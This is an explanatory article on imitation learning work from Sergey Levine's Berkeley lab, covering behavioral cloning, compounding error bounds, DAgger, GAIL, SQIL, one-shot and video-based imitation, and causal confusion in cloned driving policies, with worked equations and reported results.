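# Imitation Learning and Causal Confusion in Sergey Levine's Berkeley Lab

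## What is imitation learning, and why do copied policies go wrong?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, or another system that acts in steps, learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, most people can pick up a cup in front of a camera, but few could write a numerical score that rewards only good grasps. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the simplest form of the method back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. The main difficulty, which is nearly as old, is that a controller trained to drive can agree with the expert on almost every recorded example and still drive off the road.

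Sergey Levine, a computer scientist who joined the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, leads the Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) there. The lab works on machine learning for decision-making and control, especially robots that learn from camera images and trial and error. The Robot Report's *UC Berkeley's AI-powered robot learns Jenga whipping* (2025) describes one of the lab's robots knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The lab's imitation papers of 2017 to 2019 were joint work. Pieter Abbeel, who runs a separate robot learning lab at Berkeley, co-wrote the papers on learning from video and from a single demonstration. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student of Abbeel and Levine, and Tianhe Yu worked on the single-demonstration paper. Anca Dragan, also at Berkeley, co-wrote the paper on SQIL, an imitation method with fixed rewards. Pim de Haan, the first author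 of the causal confusion paper, lists Qualcomm AI Research and the University of Amsterdam as affiliations, but most of the work took place at Berkeley, according to a footnote.

### Copying as prediction

At each step an agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame plus the angles of its joints, and produces an action, such as a steering angle. Its policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings. An observation may show only part of the state, but most of the theory makes no distinction between the two. A demonstration is a recording of the expert at work, stored as a sequence of observation-action pairs.

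Behavioral cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary labeled dataset, like photographs with captions, and trains the policy to predict the label. In words: choose the weights that make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, write the quantity to minimize as a sum over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrated pairs:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

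The loss on a pair is 0 if the policy gives the expert's action probability 1, about 0.1 at probability 0.9, and about 4.6 at probability 0.01. When actions are continuous quantities such as torques, engineers often minimize the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's instead.

Much of cloning's appeal is that training requires only the recordings, not a robot. But the formula adds up each pair of observation and action separately, so it doesn't account for how the policy's actions affect what it observes next.

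### How a small error grows

Supervised learning assumes that the examples a model is used on come from the same source as the examples it was trained on. This is often close enough to true for a photo classifier, and mislabeling one photo doesn't change the next. The assumption fails for a policy because its actions partly determine what it observes next.

Suppose a human driver keeps to the middle of the lane throughout the demonstrations, and the cloned policy steers slightly too far left at one bend. The car is now half a meter off center, where the driver never was, so the recordings contain no example of the right action from there. The network still outputs a steering angle, but a less reliable one than it would have mid-lane. Another error is therefore more likely than the first one was, and it takes the car somewhere even less like the recordings. This mismatch between the situations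 in the training data and those the policy encounters when it runs is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in many papers. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) credits Dean Pomerleau with observing it in 1989.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe a clear example of this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because no demonstration showed how to escape. More demonstrations didn't help, since the planner never got stuck and its recordings therefore never included an escape.

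Ross and Bagnell proved that the clone's expected number of mistakes can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the task, and $\varepsilon$ is the average probability, per step, that the clone picks a different action from the expert in the states that the *expert* visits. A test on held-out recordings estimates $\varepsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

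The extra factor of $T$ is easy to reconstruct. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps is compatible with a policy that errs with probability 0.1 on the first step and never on any later step, so long as it stays on the expert's path. Suppose that a wrong first action leads somewhere from which every later action is wrong too. Then one run in ten contains 100 mistakes, and the average is 10. (If the policy spreads its errors evenly over the 100 steps, the same kind of trap gives about 5.)

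If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states that the *learner* visits, the expected number of mistakes is again linear in $T$. It is $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1 here. For costs other than disagreement with the expert, Ross and colleagues bound the extra cost by $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road $u$ is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over cloning then disappears. The 10 also assumed an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, whereas the 0.1 assumes it on the learner's own states, where a low error rate is harder to achieve.

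### Why cloning often does better than its bound

Both figures are upper bounds. Ross and colleagues point out that cloning's total error does grow with $T^2$ on some problems, but they don't establish how common such problems are. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning gave excellent results on the benchmarks used in recent imitation papers. They attribute this to the policy network being flexible enough to represent the expert exactly. With enough data, $\varepsilon$ then falls toward zero, and so does $T^2\varepsilon$.

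They also describe a middle case, in which the network can't match the expert exactly but the expert at least occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. If the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the bound for cloning is the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. With $C$ = 5 and $u$ = 1, the bound in the example above falls from 10 mistakes to 0.5. The problem remains hard when the network is imperfect and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits.

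In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved a better bound for cloning itself, using the logarithmic loss given above. They assumed that the expert is deterministic, that the network can represent it, and that the same network is used at every step. Under those conditions, the bound on the clone's shortfall from the expert grows linearly with the length of the task, not quadratically, and querying the expert during training brings no general improvement. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer when total reward was rescaled to a fixed range.

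The results for robots are more mixed because motor commands are continuous. A policy's steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so error has to be measured as a distance rather than by counting disagreements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error from cloning can grow much faster than $T^2$ in some control systems, even when the effects of small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's data alone can have an error when it runs that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on that data.

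This is consistent with the walker result, because the theorem proves only that such systems exist, and a given robot need not be one. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the problem, two of which are already standard in robotics: action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which sample an action by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help, even with a simple policy.

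### Asking the expert again

If the trouble is that the recordings don't cover the learner's states, an obvious remedy is to collect expert labels in exactly those states. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Record the expert and clone a first policy.
2. Run that policy and store the states it reaches, mistakes included. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend its time in irrelevant places.
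3. Have the expert label each stored state with the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the old ones, retrain, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a DAgger policy trained with a human expert and about 1,000 new examples per round stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The cloned policy did not improve with more data because most of the expert's laps looked alike. In Super Mario Bros., the copied policies eventually learned to free themselves from obstacles because their training data came to include labels for that situation.

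DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of its policies has an error rate on its own states close to the lowest the network could have achieved over all the states collected. The gap shrinks with further rounds. DAgger therefore achieves the linear bound only if some setting of the network's weights does well on all those states. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add that the theory does not guarantee performance with finite data.

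DAgger needs an expert available during training. A planning program can easily label a million states, but a human has to say how to steer a car that they aren't controlling, without feeling the effect of their answer. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings. The half-trained policy also has to run during training, which is not an option on a public road. Later variants reduce the labeling. In ThriftyDAgger, as Gao and colleagues describe it, the robot requests help only in states that look unfamiliar or risky. In HG-DAgger, the human watches and takes over when the policy performs poorly.

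### Learning from a reward

The other family of remedies builds on reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. After each step $t$ the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

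Many algorithms work through a Q-value. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. Q-values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the state that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

To learn the values, an algorithm takes one recorded step (state, action, reward, next state), computes the right-hand side with its current estimates, and moves $Q(s,a)$ a little toward the result. The step can come from the current policy, an earlier version of the agent, or a human, so these algorithms store old steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly.

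To see why this helps with drift, suppose a car receives a single reward of 1 for getting back to the middle of the lane, which ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The action that completes the return has a Q-value of 1, the right action one step earlier has 0.9, and the one before that has 0.81. The value spreads backward from the lane to places where the car receives no reward. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value therefore steers back from states that no demonstration covers, provided the agent has tried enough actions in those states to estimate the values.

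Imitation, however, starts without a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior is good, then trains a policy on it. More than one reward function can fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because it makes every behavior equally good. Each method therefore has to add assumptions about what kind of reward to prefer.

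Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a classifier in place of a reward function. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The two train in alternation, with the classifier using the agent's latest behavior. An agent that has drifted away from the expert's behavior can earn more reward by returning to it. Reddy and colleagues see this incentive as one reason adversarial methods outperform behavioral cloning, though they also describe adversarial training as difficult to implement and use.

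Neither method needs the expert after the demonstrations are collected, but both usually need a large number of runs in the environment. These runs take computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot they take hours, wear out parts and require someone to put the objects back. HIL-SERL, a more recent system from Levine's lab, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and continues with reinforcement learning on the real robot, while a human steps in to correct it. According to Gao and colleagues, its mean success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for the imitation baseline.

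## How can a robot learn from one demonstration, from video, or without a reward?

Behavioral cloning needs the expert's actions in a form the robot can execute, and usually many demonstrations of each task. A video of someone sweeping a floor contains no motor commands, and the person's arm differs from the robot's. Levine's lab worked on removing these requirements separately. One method learns from video without recorded actions, and another learns a new task from a single demonstration. SQIL removes a different requirement, the learned reward that GAIL depends on. All three methods still need a lot of other data or practice.

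### Learning from video

Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation from Observation*, used videos that show what happened but not which actions the demonstrator took. The videos could also differ from the robot's own situation in what Liu and colleagues call the context, meaning the camera angle, background and object positions. Comparing pixels doesn't work well here because a small camera movement changes most of the pixels in an image even if the task is at the same stage.

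Their solution is a network that takes a frame from one video and predicts how the same moment would look in another context. It trains on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. From video $i$ it receives the frame at time $t$, written $o_t^i$. From video $j$ it receives only the opening frame $o_0^j$, which shows where the camera and the objects are. It then has to produce frame $t$ of video $j$:

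- An encoder, $\mathrm{Enc}_1$, compresses $o_t^i$ into a list of numbers, or features, $z_1$. Another encoder compresses $o_0^j$ into $z_2$.
- A translator combines $z_1$ and $z_2$ into $z_3$, the features that moment $t$ should have in context $j$.
- A decoder, $\mathrm{Dec}$, turns $z_3$ back into an image.

The training loss for each pair of frames is

$$\|\mathrm{Dec}(z_3)-o_t^j\|^2+\lambda_1\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}_1(o_t^j))-o_t^j\|^2+\lambda_2\|z_3-\mathrm{Enc}_1(o_t^j)\|^2$$

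From left to right, the terms penalize errors in the translated image, errors in reconstructing the real frame, and differences between the translated features and the real frame's features. The last term matters because the robot later compares translated features with features of its own camera images, and this comparison means little unless the two are on the same scale.

To learn a task, the robot takes a picture of its workspace, translates every demonstration into that context, and averages the translated features at each time step. Its reward at time $t$ is minus the squared distance between this average and the features of its current camera image. Reinforcement learning then finds actions that keep the distance small. In simulation, Liu and colleagues added a weak penalty on pixel differences because the encoder, trained only on expert footage, tended to produce features close to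 the expert's even when the robot behaved badly.

The method learned all four simulated tasks: reaching, pushing, sweeping and striking a ball. GAIL had a success rate of 0%, as did third-person imitation, an adversarial method designed for changes of viewpoint. This was a hard test for GAIL, which has no mechanism for handling varied contexts. A real Sawyer arm learned to ladle almonds into a pan using 60 videos of a person doing it. On average, 66% of the almonds reached the pan. A baseline that rewarded the robot for reaching the right joint angles generally failed, because the robot could turn the spoon on the way and spill the almonds in the wrong place.

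Liu and colleagues trained a separate translation model for each task, on 60 to 135 videos for the real tasks and 894 to 4,500 for the simulated ones. The videos had to cover several contexts and line up in time. The robot then still had to learn by trial and error, which took 1.25 million samples per simulated run.

The method's most important limit for learning from people is its assumption that the robot's context comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations. To make this roughly true, the researchers had the person and the robot hold the same tool and cropped the video around it. The experiments therefore show that the network can translate between scenes, but provide little evidence about whether it could translate a human hand into a gripper.

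### Learning from one demonstration

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, reduced the number of demonstrations per task by sharing data across tasks. They trained initial weights $\theta$ from which a robot can learn a new task from a single demonstration. The approach builds on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), an algorithm Finn, Abbeel and Levine had introduced the same year.

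The training data contain many tasks with at least two demonstrations each. For task $i$, the algorithm takes a gradient step on one demonstration $\tau_i$, which means a small change to the weights that reduces the cloning error $\mathcal{L}$ on it. It then measures the error of the changed weights on another demonstration $\tau_i'$ of the same task:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta,\tau_i), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\theta_i',\tau_i')$$

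Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The sum on the right, the outer loss, measures only how well $\theta$ performs after learning from $\tau_i$. If the demonstration shows a robot placing a cup in a blue bowl, the step has to shift the policy toward the blue bowl in particular, even when the bowl is somewhere else on the table. For a new task, the robot updates its policy with the same kind of step on its one demonstration and then acts.

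This inner step still needs the demonstrator's actions, because the cloning error compares the policy's output with them. To remove that requirement, Finn and colleagues replaced the inner loss with

$$\sum_t \|W y_t + b\|^2$$

where $y_t$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and training on the outer loss also sets $W$ and $b$. It looks odd at first, since nothing in the formula specifies the right action. But the formula only has to produce a useful gradient, and the outer loss, which does use recorded actions, adjusts $W$ and $b$ until it does. A new task can then come as video alone, though the training tasks can't.

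In the main experiment, a real PR2 robot had to place an object into the correct one of three containers. The robot trained on 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects and was tested on objects it had never seen. With the new method, it succeeded in 90% of 72 trials. The two baselines, a recurrent network that reads the whole demonstration and a network that sees only its final image, each succeeded in 25%. Picking a container at random would give about 33%, so the baselines had apparently learned how to place objects but not how to tell from the demonstration where to put them. Earlier work had trained the recurrent approach on 10,000 or more demonstrations, so its failure here may only show that it needs more data. With video alone, the new method succeeded in 68.33% of trials.

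The one-shot imitation task was narrow. The robot began with the object already in its gripper, and Finn and colleagues hand-coded the release. A person recorded each demonstration by operating the robot remotely, so even the demonstrations given as "video alone" showed the same robot. The test tasks involved new objects rather than new kinds of movement. Finn and colleagues state that they do not address compounding errors, and the adapted policy can still drift as other cloned policies do. The placing demonstrations were only 30 time steps long after subsampling, which probably left little time for drift to matter.

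### Learning from people

The same Berkeley group soon used videos of people as demonstrations. In *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018) computed the inner loss on a human video and the outer loss on a robot demonstration of the same task. Their learned loss combines several frames because a single frame often doesn't show what a person is doing. From one human video of a new object, the PR2 succeeded in 93.8% of placing trials, 88.9% of pushing trials and 80.0% of pick-and-place trials. With a loss that treated each frame separately, the pick-and-place success rate fell to 11.1%.

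When the person demonstrated pushing in a different room, the robot succeeded 81.8% of the time against a familiar background and 66.7% and 72.7% of the time against two new ones. Most of the additional failures came from choosing the wrong object. Training used 640 to 1,293 robot demonstrations for each type of task, plus an equal number of human videos. Yu and colleagues did not show the robot learning an entirely new motion.

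A more recent result with Levine and Finn among the authors is company research, not work from the Berkeley lab. Both are on the founding team of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned the company's model π0.5, which maps camera images and language instructions to robot actions. People wore cameras while they did household tasks, and software tracked their hands in 3D. The hand movements served as approximate actions, so this approach recovers the missing actions instead of learning without them. (It didn't recover how far the hand was open, which the model had to learn from robot data.)

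In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), a total of 14 hours of human recordings raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unseen home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53% to 63%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by color from 57% to 78%. The paper describes this as roughly a doubling, but the plain average of the four scores rose from about 42% to 66%, or 1.6 times. Models with little or no earlier training on varied robot data did not benefit from the human recordings.

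The datasets have since become much larger. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes Dyna-2, a system trained on a million hours of human video. In *HumanScale* (2026), pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video led to better generalization than pretraining on the same amount of robot data.

The best-controlled evidence on the quantity of human video shows more modest gains. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each gain amounts to 13 or 14 more successes in 240 trials, which chance alone could produce, although both types improved. Predictions of where the wrist should move improved more clearly, but predictions of finger positions did not improve consistently, which is a problem for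 tasks that depend on grip. In the real-robot tests in *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 and a model that had learned from human video without action labels both rarely managed to hang a cup, uncap a bottle or load a toaster.

### Learning with a constant reward

One-shot imitation still trains its policy by cloning, so the policy has no built-in incentive to return to the expert's path after drifting away. GAIL provides that incentive but requires training a classifier alongside the policy. Reddy and colleagues designed SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) to provide it without a classifier. SQIL requires recorded actions and practice in the environment, but no task reward or learned reward.

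SQIL modifies soft Q-learning, in which the agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$ instead of always taking the best one. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a soft maximum, $V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. There are three changes:

1. Before training, fill the replay buffer with the demonstrations and give every step in them a reward of 1.
2. Add the agent's own steps as it practices, always with a reward of 0.
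3. Draw half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the agent's steps.

The quantity to minimize is the squared Bellman error, which measures how far the current Q-values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. For a set of steps $\mathcal{D}$ with reward $r$ it is

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D},r)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\big(Q(s,a)-[\,r+\gamma V(s')\,]\big)^2$$

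SQIL computes this error on the demonstrations with $r$ = 1 and on the agent's own steps with $r$ = 0. It weights the second error by $\lambda_{\text{samp}}$ and minimizes the sum.

An idealized example with an ordinary maximum shows why this brings the agent back to the demonstrated path. Suppose the path is an endless loop and $\gamma$ = 0.9. Each step along it has a reward of 1, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. From a state one step off the path, the action that returns to it has a reward of 0 but leads to a value of 10, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Two steps off, the best action has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving the path for a state one step away also has a Q-value of 8.1, compared with 10 for staying.

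In practice, an agent that copies the expert well adds expert-like steps to the buffer with a reward of 0, so the effective reward for imitation falls over time. Sampling equally from the demonstrations and the agent's own experience keeps it from falling below $1/(1+\lambda_{\text{samp}})$, which is one half at the default setting of 1. Reddy and colleagues found that the decline did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had converged.

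The SQIL experiments tested recovery in the video game Car Racing by starting the car at a right angle to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, cloning −45 and GAIL −97, while the expert scored 480. SQIL learned to turn back through the grass, whereas the cloned policy tended to drive straight on. From the normal start, SQIL scored 704 and cloning 698, but GAIL still scored only −66. GAIL's failure is weak evidence about recovery, since it hadn't learned to drive from images even from the normal start. SQIL had practiced from the rotated start, so its result shows that it can use practice to learn a way back, which cloning can't do. The result doesn't show that SQIL can recover from a position it has never experienced.

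Experiments in Lunar Lander, a simple landing game, examined more closely which parts of the method matter. The table gives each method's best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes.

| Method | New starting position | Demonstrated starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, corrected version | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, original version | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
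| SQIL without the agent's own steps ($\lambda_{\text{samp}}$ = 0) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL without future value ($\gamma$ = 0) | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL with steps from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Regularized cloning | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

SQIL needs both the agent's own experience and the backward spread of value when the agent starts from the new position, but removing them makes little difference when it starts from the demonstrated one. The original GAIL beats SQIL, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to luck. GAIL's rewards in Lunar Lander are always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode quickly, and landing ends the episode. The corrected version removes this bias. SQIL also had some help from task-specific settings. Reddy and colleagues describe $\lambda_{\text{samp}}$ = 1 as a good default, but they used 0.01 for Car Racing and 0.000001 for Lunar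 Lander.

Reddy and colleagues also describe SQIL as equivalent to regularized cloning, which adds the penalty $\delta^2$ with $r$ = 0 to the ordinary cloning loss. Their derivation doesn't quite support this. Write $x_t = Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ for the reward that the Q-values imply at a demonstrated step. The cloning loss at that step is $V(s_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)$, which equals $-x_t + V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Adding the penalty with a weight of one half gives

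$$\tfrac12 x_t^2 - x_t = \tfrac12(x_t-1)^2-\tfrac12$$

plus the leftover $V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The squared term is SQIL's loss on demonstrations, and it explains where the reward of 1 comes from. If $\gamma$ = 1, the leftovers cancel along each demonstration except for $V(s_0)$, the value of the initial state. (With a smaller $\gamma$, parts of the later values remain as well.) The derivation also assumes that all demonstrations start in the same state.

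Regularized cloning therefore minimizes SQIL's loss plus $V(s_0)$, and the extra term seems to matter. The two methods score almost the same from the demonstrated start, but from the new one regularized cloning scores 0.66 and SQIL 0.89. They are better described as closely related than as equivalent. Reddy and colleagues also leave open whether SQIL, even with unlimited demonstrations, would visit states as often as the expert does.

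## What is causal confusion, and can it be repaired?

De Haan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two copies of a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver. The first copy receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both copies predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the brake light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the light is still off, so the car doesn't stop.

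The rule is useless on the road but very accurate on the recordings. If the driver stops once every 1,000 frames and the light lags the pedal by one frame, "brake if the light is on" is wrong on only two frames per stop, an error rate of 0.2%. It fails on the first frame of braking and the first frame after the driver lets go. Those two frames best show why the driver brakes, but they barely affect the average error that cloning minimizes.

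This is causal confusion, also called "causal misidentification" in the 2019 paper. The policy relies on a nuisance variable, here the brake light, that correlates with the expert's action but didn't cause it. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the car failed because the recordings didn't show how to return to the lane. Here the recordings do show the right response to a pedestrian, but the policy still learns to base that response on the wrong cue.

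### Why the light predicts braking

De Haan and colleagues divide the observation at time $t$ into variables $X_1^t, X_2^t, \dots$. Some of these, such as the pedestrian's position, influence the expert's action $A^t$, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, $Z^t=[X^{t-1},A^{t-1}]$, influence all of these variables.

If a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago, the driver braked, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver is still braking. The light and the braking therefore occur together in the recordings, even though the light doesn't affect the driver.

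When the clone drives, the previous action in $Z^t$ is the clone's own. If the clone didn't brake a moment ago, the brake light is off, so it doesn't brake now either. The correlation held only because a competent driver was choosing the actions.

An intervention would show that the light does not cause the driver to brake. In the recordings, $p(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})$ is close to 1. But if someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would brake no more often than usual. So $p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))$, where $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable from outside, would equal the overall rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model which predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have identified the true causes.

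### Evidence from games and simulated driving

To test for the problem, they added a nuisance variable to five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two clones with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One received the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in its place or, in the Atari games, the unaltered image.

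All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more data, the clones that didn't receive the previous action approached the expert's reward, while the clones that received it needed far more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action predicted held-out actions better than the other clone but scored lower.

For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In that paper, Wang, Devin and colleagues trained driving policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies received a front camera image and an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also included the car's own recent path.

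| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out data ("perplexity") | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

History improved prediction but made the driving worse. The same thing happened when the overhead view always had north at the top, with the loss falling from 0.969 to 0.853 and the distance from 235.85 to 96.70. Adding a road map instead made both prediction and driving slightly worse, so only history combined better prediction with worse driving. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. I think it's strong evidence only of the symptom, because nobody checked what the policy was using the history for. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data.

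Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for copying directly. They cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks, using the last two observations as input, and measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The clones were more predictable than their experts on all six tasks. On Hopper, the clone's prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. One walking robot kept its knee extended until it fell over, and some clones controlling a running robot never started moving.

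These clones did not receive the previous action, but could infer it from the two observations. Having two observations still improved the reward on five of the six tasks, because a single observation left out the robot's velocity. A clone can therefore benefit from the extra information while also copying past actions.

### Why the recordings were not enough

An obvious way to find the nuisance variables is to use statistics alone. Causal discovery algorithms try this by testing which variables remain informative once others are known. In the graph above, a variable that causes $A^t$ should help predict it even when $Z^t$ is known.

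On MountainCar this test failed. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the planted nuisance variable shared 0.654. Conditioning on $Z^t$ reduced these figures to 0.013 and 0.019 for the true causes and 0.027, the highest of the three, for the nuisance variable. An algorithm using this test would classify none of the three as a cause.

The reason is that MountainCar is deterministic. The car's previous position, velocity and action determine its current position exactly, so once $Z^t$ is known, the current position adds no information. This violates faithfulness, the assumption that two variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it. Many robot tasks are at least partly deterministic, so de Haan and colleagues concluded that they needed interventions.

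### Searching for the right inputs

Their repair has two stages. The first trains a single network to imitate the expert under every possible choice of inputs. A mask $G$ has one entry per variable, 1 to keep it and 0 to hide it, and the policy for that mask is

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G])$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Training draws a new random mask for each example. The network also receives the mask itself, since otherwise it couldn't tell a hidden variable from one whose value happens to be zero.

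The second stage looks for the best mask. In the version that runs policies, it works as follows:

1. Draw a mask and run its policy for one episode.
2. Record the return, which is the total reward for the episode.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask, using all episodes so far.
4. Draw the next mask, favoring variables with positive weights, and repeat. At the end, keep the variables whose weights are positive.

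Here is an example with invented returns for a task like MountainCar, where a return closer to zero is better.

| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Return (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −120 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −170 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −150 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −160 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the policy sees the previous action, and seeing it lowers the return by 50 points. Comparing the first row with the third gives a weight of +30 for position, and comparing the first with the fifth gives +40 for velocity. With a constant of −190, these weights fit all five returns exactly. The best mask is 110, which keeps position and velocity and hides the previous action.

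With three variables, it would be easy to try all eight masks. With 30 there are more than a billion, but the regression has only 31 numbers to estimate because it assumes that each variable contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. It can therefore lead to a poor choice of mask if a variable helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

The other version uses the expert instead of the reward. It collects states by running a mixture of the masked policies, picks those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. Unlike plain cloning, the repair needs either a reward for each episode or an expert who can answer questions.

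### How well the repair worked

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes of running policies brought the reward close to that of the clone without the nuisance variable, and the search found the correct mask. GAIL, the adversarial method, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. It seems not to suffer from causal confusion, since its learning curves with and without the previous action didn't differ significantly. On the Atari games, GAIL never got above chance.

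Querying the expert closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On Atari, expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy scores.

In the Atari games, masking individual pixels would not work, so the researchers first trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe a separate feature of the scene. Compression alone lowered performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the repair restored reward to the level of clones that used the same compressed images without the planted number, and in Enduro it recovered part of the lost reward.

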